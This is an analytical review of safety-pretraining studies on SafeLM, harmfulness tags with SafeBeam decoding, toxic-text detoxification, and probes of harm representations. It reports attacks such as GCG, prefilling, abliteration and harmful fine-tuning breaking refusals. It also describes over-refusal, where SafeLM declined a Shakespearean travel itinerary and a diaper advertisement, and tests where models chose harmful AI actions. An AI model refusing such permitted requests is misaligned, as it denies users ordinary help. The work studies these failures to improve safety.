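Training on safe text alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference between the two training runs could partly be chance, but Sam and colleagues found the same pattern in base models, where those pretrained on safe text alone were the least safe under ordinary sampling.

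Moral education had the smallest effect of the three kinds of synthetic data in Maini and colleagues' results, although they credit it with the largest gain. The model with moral education was the safest because it also had everything else. The order matters too, because the Moral Education articles are rewritten refusal dialogues. The two probably teach much the same lesson, so whichever was added second would have had less left to contribute. The series doesn't include a model trained on unchanged web text plus refusals, which would be the cheapest option for a developer who doesn't want to score and rewrite a whole corpus.

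In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested how well some of these models kept refusing harmful requests after the finished models were tampered with. Models pretrained on a combination of these kinds of data kept their refusals best. The study used only 50 harmful requests per model, and one of its co-authors, Sachin Goyal, also worked on SafeLM.

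Li and colleagues are more sceptical about rewriting. They built an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld, in which invented drugs cause invented health effects. A model may explain what a drug does, including its dangerous side effects, but must refuse to name a drug that would cause a given dangerous effect. They trained small models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about these drugs.

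One model's training text left out every sentence that went from a dangerous effect to a drug that causes it. After benign fine-tuning, the model still gave the forbidden answer to 43.2% of harmful requests, because it could infer the answer from sentences that went from the drug to the effect. The rate was 62.0% for another model, whose training text kept the forbidden sentences but paired them with a statement that the effect was dangerous. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

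This seems to contradict SafeLM's results, where rephrasing was better than removal. The results probably differ because harm in MedSafetyWorld consists of a single fact, so a rewrite that keeps the fact keeps the harm. Many of the requests in SafeLM's tests, such as those for an insulting message, require no rare knowledge, so the outcome depends on whether the model complies. The same difference between knowledge and behaviour appeared in the filtering experiments. Rephrasing is probably a poor way to keep a model from learning how to make a weapon, since it deliberately preserves information.

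### What the 8% figure compares

The last step in the table, from 20.0% to about 8%, combines a change in the training data with a change in how the model generates text. The first five models generated text in the ordinary way, but the sixth used SafeBeam, which drops the continuations that the model associates most strongly with the harmfulness tag.

According to a published summary of the results, the tagged model's rate of harmful answers after training on mathematics was about 23% with ordinary decoding and 8.3% with SafeBeam. For the base models, the rates were about 29% and 12%. If these figures are right, the tags helped after the mathematics training only when SafeBeam used them, since the model without tags had already reached 20.0%. Li and colleagues also call the tags "substantially less effective" without SafeBeam.

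The headline comparison is between a standard model with ordinary decoding and a curated model with a special decoder, SafeBeam. When both models use ordinary decoding, the curated corpus cuts the rate of harmful answers from 38.8% to about 20%. That is about three fifths of the total reduction, and the rest depends on SafeBeam.

A standard model can't use SafeBeam, which depends on tagging, but a developer can protect such a model during generation in other ways. Welbl and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced toxic continuations by letting a separate classifier choose among several candidates. A fair test of the whole system, including SafeBeam, would give the standard model a guard like this, with a similar amount of extra computation.

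Ordinary beam search would be another useful control. After safety training, a model's most probable response to a harmful request is usually a refusal. Beam search tends to find probable responses, while sampling sometimes picks less probable ones, so some of SafeBeam's advantage over sampling may come from the beam search rather than the tag.

People who download a model's parameters can also choose their own decoding method, so 20% is a better estimate of how safe a model with public parameters will be when other people use it.

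### Tags in pretraining or in fine-tuning

Adding tags only during fine-tuning would take far less compute than adding them during pretraining, and other researchers had already tried it. Maini and colleagues compared the two and found that, after further training on mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining and about 30% for a standard model with tags only in fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning does not remove unsafe behaviour learned in pretraining.

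Tagging during pretraining may work better than tagging only in fine-tuning, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The 8% model also had rephrased text, refusals and moral lessons in its pretraining data, and the 30% model had none of these. The curated data reached 20.0% without tags, so it could account for much of the difference. Maini and colleagues also don't say whether they used SafeBeam with the late-tagged model. Separating the two effects would require a model with curated pretraining data and tags only in fine-tuning. The older experiments by Korbak and colleagues isolate timing better, because they used the same text throughout and changed only when tagging began. Early tagging also worked better there, though in much smaller models and for toxicity rather than refusals.

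Late tags did have some effect, since 30% is about nine points below the standard model's 38.8%.

Maini and colleagues also tried inserting tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of the positions in harmful text, with all the curated data in place. The 5% rate gave the lowest attack success rate, which they explain as a balance between a signal that is too sparse and one that is too strong. Another possible reason is that the more frequent the tags are in training, the more strongly their absence suggests that text is safe. After 60 words without a tag, an ideal model would divide the odds of harm by about 6 at the 3% rate, 22 at the 5% rate and more than 500 at the 10% rate. Users don't write tags, so at the 10% rate the model would soon treat almost any long request as safe, and SafeBeam would have to choose between candidates using tiny differences.

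### Standard benchmarks

Maini and colleagues report that the safety data did not make their models less capable. Over nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the model trained on unchanged web text averaged 42.8%, and the one trained with rephrased, refusal and moral data averaged 42.9%. The largest losses were on GSM8K (from 7.0% to 4.7%) and TriviaQA (from 35.2% to 33.3%), with small gains elsewhere. They list no benchmark scores for the tagged model that produced the 8.4%.

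Sam and colleagues later trained models on the same kinds of data and found no drop in test scores either. Their model trained with safety data from the start averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% for one trained on safe text alone.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. It compares the public version of SafeLM after safety fine-tuning with SmolLM2, the open model whose design SafeLM copies, after the same kind of fine-tuning. SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four tests and SmolLM2 averaged 48.0%, which Shang and colleagues describe as a trade-off between safety and general ability.

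The comparison looks different once the scores from Maini and colleagues' own models are added. In this table, the first two columns of scores are theirs, and the last two are from Shang and colleagues:

| Test | Random guessing | Unchanged web text | Curated text, no tags | Public SafeLM | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 27.4% | 28.8% | 26.6% | 49.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 45.8% |
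| GSM8K | about 0% | 7.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 31.8% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 57.5% | 60.6% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Average | about 24% | 27.7% | 28.5% | 27.4% | 48.0% |

The model trained on unchanged web text, with no safety data, averaged 27.7%, about 20 points behind SmolLM2. SafeLM was 20.6 points behind SmolLM2, so nearly all of that gap was present without safety data. The averages are only roughly comparable because different teams ran the tests and may have set them up differently.

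The amount of training is the most obvious explanation. Locus Lab lists 600 billion tokens for SafeLM, whereas Hugging Face gives about 11 trillion for SmolLM2, roughly 18 times as many. That could explain most of the gap, but Hugging Face also used a different mixture of text, with several stages of training. In one example, Shang and colleagues name the Instruct version of SmolLM2 as their starting model. Hugging Face had already post-trained this version, so if the team used it throughout, it would have had a further advantage, particularly in mathematics.

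In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, SafeLM beat their own standard model by 51.7% to 47.6% on six tests of general knowledge and common sense. The standard model trained on 100 billion tokens, a sixth of SafeLM's budget, and SafeLM's additional training more than made up for any loss in performance from the safety data.

The evidence does not show that safety data made SafeLM weak, but it doesn't quite rule out a loss of capability. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the model trained on unchanged text did about as well as guessing, so these tests would have missed any damage. The best evidence that the loss is small comes from tests on which the models did well, such as ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the score went from 76.0% to 76.4%. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model with SmolLM2's training budget, and such a model would have much more knowledge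 for the safety data to displace.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can score well on safety tests by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that can sound harmful. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. Maini's team found no increase in refusals and some improvement in helpfulness, although their introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". Sam and colleagues found that models that started on safety data earlier in pretraining complied with more of the requests in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

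Li and colleagues got a different result with the public SafeLM. GPT-5.4-mini judged 88.7% of its answers to 300 everyday requests to be helpful, compared with 93.7% for their own standard model. SafeLM declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas, because this would not be "culturally appropriate or historically accurate". It also declined to write an advertisement for diapers, on the grounds that it couldn't help sell products related to children.

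These refusals resemble the training data. SafeLM seems to have learned the fixed pattern of the refusal dialogues well enough to apply it to harmless requests. PHTest might not reveal this problem, because its requests resemble harmful ones, unlike the two SafeLM refused.

SafeLM also scored only 13.1% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit, compared with 27.4% for the standard model. Li and colleagues attribute this to severe over-refusal, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, since SafeLM gave unhelpful answers to only about 11% of everyday requests, five percentage points more than the standard model. The two models also had different post-training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on part of Tulu 3, a broad mixture of instruction data, while SafeLM had mainly seen ordinary chatbot conversations and safety examples. A fair test would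 give both models the same post-training. Shang and colleagues did this but did not measure over-refusal.

SafeLM's answers were not worse overall. GPT-5.4-mini compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and preferred SafeLM's 38% of the time and the standard model's 23% of the time. Li and colleagues were also testing their own rival method, so they had some reason to look for SafeLM's weaknesses, but the examples they print are hard to dispute.

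### How the public model holds up

Shang and colleagues confirmed the main claim about SafeLM's durability. They tested the public model without SafeBeam, always choosing the most probable next token, on the same four sets of harmful requests that Maini and colleagues used. Training on mathematics raised SafeLM's average attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.8%, and SmolLM2's from 2.6% to 14.2%. After this training, SafeLM still refused every request from TDC and AdvBench.

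These rates are far lower than those of Maini and colleagues, who measured 20.0% for a model trained on the same kinds of data and 38.8% for their standard model. The decoding method may explain part of the difference. A model that gives a refusal a 70% probability will always refuse if it picks the most probable response, but will comply about 30% of the time if it samples. The fine-tuning may also have differed. The two studies agree on which model is safer, but neither reliably estimates how often a fine-tuned SafeLM would comply with a harmful request in practice.

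The size of SafeLM's advantage in this test is also uncertain, because SmolLM2 was pretrained for much longer and on different text. A weak model may sometimes fail to give harmful help because it can't. Li and colleagues note that small models sometimes answer a harmful request incoherently, without refusing or complying. A classifier that looks for harmful content would count that as safe. The comparison by Maini and colleagues is better in this respect because their two models differ mainly in the safety data.

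Shang and colleagues then replaced part of the mathematics with harmful questions and answers, and tested the models on 500 other harmful questions from the same source. SafeLM complied with 23.2% of the questions when harmful examples made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, and with 40.8% when they made up 40%. SmolLM2 complied with 38.4% after fine-tuning on mathematics alone. SafeLM thus kept a good part of its advantage even when some of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

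SafeLM did much worse in the harsher tests by Li and colleagues. It refused nearly all direct requests, but two standard attacks, GCG and prefilling, easily got past its refusals. After they fine-tuned it on harmful answers, the attack success rate rose above 75%, as it did for their standard model. Adding SafeBeam still left the rate above 60%, though this may understate SafeBeam's benefit, because the public model was probably pretrained without tags.

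All three groups used GSM8K, a set of maths problems, for their benign fine-tuning of SafeLM, so how well its safety lasts after other harmless training is largely untested. Ordinary instruction-following examples may do more damage than mathematics, because they train a model to comply, which is closer to the behaviour that refusals have to override.

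## Can more toxic text make a model easier to detoxify?

Maini and colleagues rewrote or labelled the harmful text in SafeLM's corpus so that the model would rarely see it without some kind of comment. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* proposes nearly the opposite, adding a lot of raw toxic text and dealing with the toxicity after pretraining. (The paper is by Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard, not the Li and colleagues who built MedSafetyWorld.) In their small models, adding some toxic text made the output easier to detoxify. Their explanation is less well supported than the result, and the added text makes a model more toxic if nobody detoxifies it afterwards.

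### Why a rare concept might be hard to control

The argument for training on more toxic text starts from two earlier findings. Longpre and colleagues found that strict toxicity filters make a model worse at recognising toxicity. Post-training also seems to bypass a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. If developers can't remove what the model knows about toxicity, they might as well improve that knowledge so that the model can better tell when its own text is toxic.

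Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's activations. A model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some overlap, which researchers call superposition. The Harvard team suspect that a concept that is rare in the training text gets a direction that overlaps heavily with those of unrelated concepts.

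This matters for activation steering. Let $v$ be the direction for toxicity and $u$ the direction for some harmless concept, such as politics, both of length 1. To make the model less toxic, a developer subtracts a multiple α of $v$ from the activation $h$, which changes the amount of "politics" in the activation too:

$$u \cdot (h - \alpha v) = u \cdot h - \alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

If the toxicity and politics directions are at right angles, $u \cdot v$ is zero and steering doesn't affect politics. If $u \cdot v$ is 0.8, steering shifts the politics component 80% as much as the toxicity component, and the model may get worse at writing about politics. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with other concepts, the developer could steer harder with the same damage to the model's other abilities.

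To measure the overlap, the team define the entanglement of a feature as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

They use the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones do.

In a plane, for example, three lines spaced evenly at 60 degrees each have an entanglement of 0.5. If the lines shift so that one is almost at right angles to the other two, its entanglement falls nearly to zero, but the other two nearly overlap, with an entanglement close to 1. A cleaner direction for toxicity could therefore make other concepts harder to separate. The team illustrate this with a similar drawing but don't measure it in their language models.

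### Twelve features in four dimensions

They first tested the idea on artificial data from three Markov chains, which are random processes where the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chains used the same four symbols but followed different rules, and each could produce four distinct sequences. They counted each sequence as a feature, for 12 in total, and then trained a tiny transformer whose activations had only four dimensions.

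Some overlap is unavoidable here. For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives the lowest possible value for the most entangled feature:

$$\max_i E_i \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11 \times 4}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43$$

Reaching exactly 0.43 would require every pair of directions to overlap by the same amount, which is impossible for 12 directions in four dimensions. One arrangement reaches 0.5.

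The team made one chain rare, gradually increased its share of the training data, and trained ten models for each mixture. Features from the common chains had an entanglement of about 0.8, so the models arranged their directions much less efficiently than they could have. The rare chain's features were more entangled at first, but their entanglement dropped sharply and approached that of the others as the chain's share grew.

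So rarity did make a concept more entangled in this setting. But the rare features only caught up with the common ones, so the result is relevant to toxicity only if toxicity is underrepresented in ordinary training text. The model also had only four dimensions, which makes crowding far more severe than in a real model.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, the team trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4 and the toxic text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the amount of 4chan text so that it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, for a total of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture. They don't recommend a share as high as 25%, and included it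 only to make sure they would find the best one.

C4 isn't free of toxicity, since Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter removed 78% of it. The experiment therefore compares a little toxic text with a lot.

The team then trained a linear probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The probes had to classify 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups that people had rated for toxicity. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. (The reported p-value of 0.0002 is larger than one would expect with such a narrow interval, so one of the two figures may be off.)

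The average gain of about one point was small. The increase in highly accurate heads was more useful because the team's steering method adjusts only the most accurate heads.

They also looked up the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan text. Both lists include names of groups, such as "Gay" for the clean model and "Jews" for the other. Both directions may therefore partly reflect any mention of a group, not just hostility towards it, which is a common problem with toxicity classifiers. Steering away from such a direction could make a model avoid discussing these groups.

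The added text did little harm to general ability. The average over eight standard tests stayed at 51% or 52% for every mixture.

### Steering, fine-tuning and preference training

The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of the 30 most accurate heads while the model writes. The team tried it at three strengths, along with a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

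They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts* (RTP), and used Perspective API to score the output from 0 to 100 for toxicity. To check for damage, they measured the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column:

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RTP, clean model | RTP, 10% toxic | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
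| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

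The model trained on more toxic text was more toxic than the clean model when neither was detoxified, but less toxic whenever both received the same detoxification treatment. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 33 points, compared with 5 points for the clean model.

The loss columns fit the team's explanation less well. If the toxicity direction were cleaner, steering along it should do less collateral damage. But medium and strong steering raised the 10% model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's. Under strong steering, the 10% model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so it gave the actual next token about half as much probability as before. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same strength setting may shift the two models by different amounts.

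Comparing the models at a similar loss avoids this problem. On ToxiGen, the 10% model is still much less toxic. It scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model only got down to 19.8, at a loss of 2.88. On RTP, its advantage is small under weak steering and disappears as steering gets stronger, with the clean model scoring 13.3 at a loss of 2.88 and the 10% model 14.3 at a loss of 2.85. The team trained their probes on ToxiGen, and if they took the steering directions from the same texts, that might explain why steering worked much better there.

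The DPO result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on choosing heads or strengths, and DPO hardly affected the loss. DPO barely changed the clean model, but it lowered the 10% model's RTP score from 46.1 to 13.0, even though the preference data wasn't specifically about toxicity. In 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts* found that further training on selected text left models toxic in response to some prompts, and asked whether a model could ever fully forget the toxic text in its pretraining data. The DPO result partly answers that question, since DPO at least made the model much less inclined to produce such text.

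There are also practical reasons to care more about DPO than about steering. Castillo and colleagues point to the AxBench benchmark, where steering vectors did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. Steering also has the same weakness as SafeBeam, because someone who downloads the parameters can run the model without it, and that model would be more toxic than one trained on clean text. DPO changes the parameters themselves, so anyone who downloads the model gets its effect too. The experiment shows that harmless behaviour was easier to bring out, but the team didn't test whether DPO's effect survives benign fine-tuning.

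Supervised fine-tuning made much less difference. The 10% model ended up only 1.7 points below the clean one on ToxiGen, although it had started 8 points above.

### More readable, but only up to a point more controllable

With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the best ToxiGen score was 26.9 at 15% 4chan text, and it rose to 29.3 at 20%.

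By contrast, the models' ability to recognise toxic text when asked kept improving as the share of toxic training text increased. Beyond about 10%, more toxic text therefore made toxicity easier for the model to detect but harder for the developer to suppress. The team compared probes only between the clean model and the 25% model, which is past the best point for steering, so they haven't shown that probe accuracy predicts how easy a model is to control.

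They also chose the 10% model because it had the lowest toxicity under steering on ToxiGen, then reported its ToxiGen scores as the main result. Using the same test to pick the best of several models and to report its results tends to exaggerate the gain. A 20-point gap is too large to come entirely from this selection, but the selection makes it less certain that 10% is the ideal share of toxic text.

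### The comparison with labelled text

The team also compared their approach with MEDA and INST, the two methods that label training text by toxicity. MEDA scored 22.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 on RTP with a loss of 2.71, and INST scored 19.0 and 30.1 with a loss of 2.73. The 10% model with weak steering beat both on all three measures. The team conclude that developers can skip the labels, which add artificial strings to the training text, and include more toxic text instead.

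These baselines look weak, however. INST lowered toxicity on RTP by only about one point, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues reported reductions of 60% to 70% on prompts from the same collection, though with a different measure. The team's version of MEDA also seems to use the exact scores that worked badly in the original study. The team doesn't say which text it labelled. If it labelled only C4, few of the examples would have been toxic, and the model would have had little chance to learn the difference between toxic and non-toxic text.

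A fairer test would train models on the mixture of C4 and 4chan text with and without toxicity labels, then apply steering or DPO to both. Labeling is compatible with adding toxic text, since the labels mark which text is toxic and the added posts provide more examples.

### Adversarial prompts

The team also used GCG, an automated method for finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards, to attack some of the models with 200 harmful requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

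The team suggest that toxic pretraining can harden a model against such prompts, but the difference between 46% and 38.5% could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{200} + \frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

The 7.5-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. If the models were equally robust, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. A request-by-request comparison might be more sensitive if the team used the same 200 requests for both models, but they report only the totals. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's language more than the clean model's, so some attacks on it may have failed because its answers made less sense.

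### Toxic, or just different from C4?

The team kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall, up to 28% more. To check whether this mattered, they compared models at the same number of training tokens, but only on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 31.2% with no toxic data to 32.8% at 20%. They didn't repeat the steering or DPO experiments this way. Still, the 10% model had only about a tenth more text than the clean one, and that alone seems unlikely to have halved its toxicity under weak steering.

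A bigger problem is that 4chan posts differ from C4 in many ways besides toxicity. They are informal political posts from an anonymous forum, while C4 consists of web pages that Google had already cleaned. A model trained on both could learn a direction for "forum talk", and steering away from it would also reduce toxicity, much as prompting with Wikipedia's address did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. ToxiGen also consists of statements about minorities, a frequent topic on that board, so the added posts may have helped by giving the model practice with the kind of text in the test.

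The obvious control is to add the same amount of polite forum text instead, or the least toxic posts from 4chan. If that made the models just as easy to steer, the toxicity would not be what helped. The experiment would take little compute, since the team trained each model in under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

### How many examples does a concept need?

The idea that frequent concepts get cleaner representations has some independent support. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. For each type of fact, they fitted one linear formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, that turns the model's representation of the subject $s$ ("Miles Davis") into that of the object $o$ ("trumpet"). They then tested whether using this formula to edit the subject's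 representation would change the model's answer, for example from trumpet to guitar. If such edits usually work, the model represents that type of fact almost linearly.

They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the pretraining text, which was about two trillion tokens for the two OLMo models. The counts correlated strongly (0.82) with how well the editing worked. Editing worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training the pairs reached those counts.

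Models could also recall facts that they didn't represent linearly. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, but editing worked only 44% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues found a correlation, and only for facts. A broad concept like toxicity probably needs many more examples than a pair of names does. But if toxicity has a similar threshold, an ordinary web crawl may be well past it, which would explain why the Harvard team's probes improved by only about a point. Developers of larger models would then have even less reason to add toxic text. If 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token corpus were toxic, that would be 20 billion tokens, as many as in the Harvard team's whole clean corpus.

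Research on larger models points the same way. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked in OLMo-3-7B for directions that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. These directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model, though they kept changing after they formed. So a model of this size developed a usable direction for bad behaviour early on, without developers adding bad text for that purpose.

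How much harmful data damages a model may depend on its share of the corpus. *No Safe Dose* tested this in image generators by using the same 96,000 unsafe images in two datasets. The model's output was 20.6% unsafe when they made up 1.2% of about 8 million images, and 26.2% unsafe when they made up 9.6% of 1 million. If language models behave similarly, and if clean representations of toxicity depend on the number of toxic examples, a developer with a large corpus could include enough toxic text while keeping its share low.

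### Other experiments with bad data

The researchers in the image study also fine-tuned all their models on the same harmless pictures, and every model became less safe. The model trained on no unsafe images got worse by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 6.0 points for the others trained on about 8 million images. Its lead over the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9, but it was still the safest. This fine-tuning wasn't meant to make the models safer, so it doesn't show whether the models trained on more unsafe images would have been easier to detoxify.

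Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the Harvard team's idea, although they studied misbehaviour by AI systems and not toxic language. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system makes a harmful choice. Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. On questions related to the documents, the base model trained with them chose the bad action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary base model. After both models received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the one trained with the added documents chose the bad action less often than the ordinary one.

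Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect the Harvard team described. However, they trained only one model per condition, and when they added the bad documents in other ways, only near the end of pretraining, the models misbehaved more, even after post-training. The timing of bad examples may therefore matter as much as their number, since a model that sees them late gets less ordinary training afterwards.

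Adding documents that showed AI systems choosing well helped far more than filtering out text about AI. The base model picked the bad action 45% of the time with ordinary training, 31% with filtering, and 9% with the added documents. After post-training, with a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for the model trained on the added documents and 34% for the ordinary model.

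*IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes the opposite approach, estimating which tokens in the training text contribute most to toxic output and suppressing their influence during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in an untreated model, and up to three times less than with methods such as DPO. These are best-case results from different models and tests, so it isn't clear which approach would work better in a direct comparison.

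In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the good documents often described an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model can learn from such a document what the harmful action is and why it might be tempting, without being trained to carry it out. This may be a safer way to teach a model about harm than adding raw toxic text, which also trains it to write such text.

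## Do tags make harm easier to read from a model's internal states?

Adding raw toxic text to the corpus improved the Harvard team's toxicity probes by only about one percentage point. A harmfulness tag should help probes more, because predicting where the tag will appear requires the model to estimate whether the text is harmful. Sam and colleagues got their best probe results from models trained with tags from the beginning, but those models were usually the safest only when SafeBeam chose their answers.

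### Four starting points for the same data

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with SafeLM's size and design on 600 billion tokens each and varied when they added the safety data that Maini and colleagues had made for SafeLM. The rest of the training mixture was safe web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic textbooks. The safety data entered after 0%, 20% (120 billion), 60% (360 billion) or 100% of the tokens. The 100% model never saw the safety data, so it is what a developer would get by filtering out all the unsafe pages and not replacing them.

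They ran this schedule both with and without tags. The untagged models got only the rewritten material, such as rephrased pages and refusals. Each pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. Every model then had the same post-training and a round of benign fine-tuning on school mathematics.

Sam and colleagues probed a model's activations using web pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored for harm. They recorded the activations at the last token of each page, fitted a logistic regression to those from 500 safe and 500 unsafe pages, and measured its AUC on other pages. They did this for the first, 13th and last layers, before and after post-training.

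A probe on these models has about 2,000 weights and is trained on only 1,000 examples, so it could fit almost any labelling of them. Its AUC on new pages therefore depends on how much the difference between safe and unsafe text stands out from everything else that varies between pages. That makes the AUC a reasonable measure of salience, which Burns and colleagues thought would make a concept easier to elicit.

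Starting the safety data earlier improved the AUC only slightly without tags and more with them, and the model that had tags from the start had the highest AUC. The pattern was similar in all three layers. Sam and colleagues present these results as charts without numbers, so it is hard to say how much better the best model was. Their error bands come from five random seeds, probably for the probe and not for pretraining, since pretraining is expensive. If they pretrained each model once, the bands don't show how much the AUC would vary between models trained the same way.

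### Why predicting a tag makes harm linear

The last step of a language model is simple enough to explain why a tag should help a linear probe. Let $h$ be the activation in the last layer after the model has processed a text $x$. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $g_y$, which is the same for every text. The model multiplies $h$ by each output vector to get a score and turns the scores into probabilities, as *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) sets out:

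$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot g_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot g_{y'})}$$

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this formula, together with the usual training loss, encourages models to represent concepts as directions. The harmfulness tag is a token like any other, so it has an output vector too. If we divide its probability by that of any other token and take the logarithm, the denominator cancels:

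$$\log \frac{p(\text{tag} \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = h \cdot (g_{\text{tag}} - g_y)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as a linear probe, with $g_{\text{tag}} - g_y$ as the weights. The model can make the tag more likely relative to another token only by moving $h$ along that difference. If the training data tags both a racist tirade and a page of amateur medical advice, the model has to shift its last activation in the same direction for both, even though the texts have little in common.

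The shift has to be large. The tag takes up about 5% of the positions in harmful text, so its ideal probability is 0.05 times the probability that the text is harmful. That is 0.00005 for a bread recipe with a 0.1% chance of being harmful and about 0.05 for a tirade with a 99% chance. The natural logarithms are −9.9 and −3.0, so the tag's score has to be about 6.9 higher for the tirade, apart from any change in the softmax denominator. A probe that used the tag's output vector as its weights would probably rank the tirade above the recipe.

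Ordinary words provide a weaker signal of the same kind. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats the next token's probability as a sum over hidden concepts, much like the average over good and bad text that control tokens are meant to avoid. Many concepts contribute to the probability of a word like "stupid", which appears in insults, apologies and film reviews. The tag appears only in text that the scorers flagged, so only one term of the sum remains, and the tag's probability follows the probability of harm almost exactly. Models without tags still have to predict words that are more common in harmful text, so a probe can also detect harm from their internal states, though less cleanly.

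The tag's score follows the natural logarithm of the probability of harm, so it separates harmless text from suspicious text much better than it separates suspicious text from obviously harmful text. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 50% increases the logarithm by 6.2, while raising it from 50% to 99% adds only 0.7. The tag is also the same for mild and severe harm, so it doesn't train the model to grade severity.

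### Earlier layers and other kinds of harm

This argument applies only to the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the published proofs about linear structure also cover only that layer, although researchers often cite them to justify probing other layers. Earlier layers have to supply the information for predicting the tag, but they can store it in any form that later layers can decode.

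Each layer adds its result to the previous layer's activation, so a harm signal from an early layer remains unless something cancels it. This may be why the AUC followed a similar pattern in the first and 13th layers, but the output formula doesn't guarantee that similarity.

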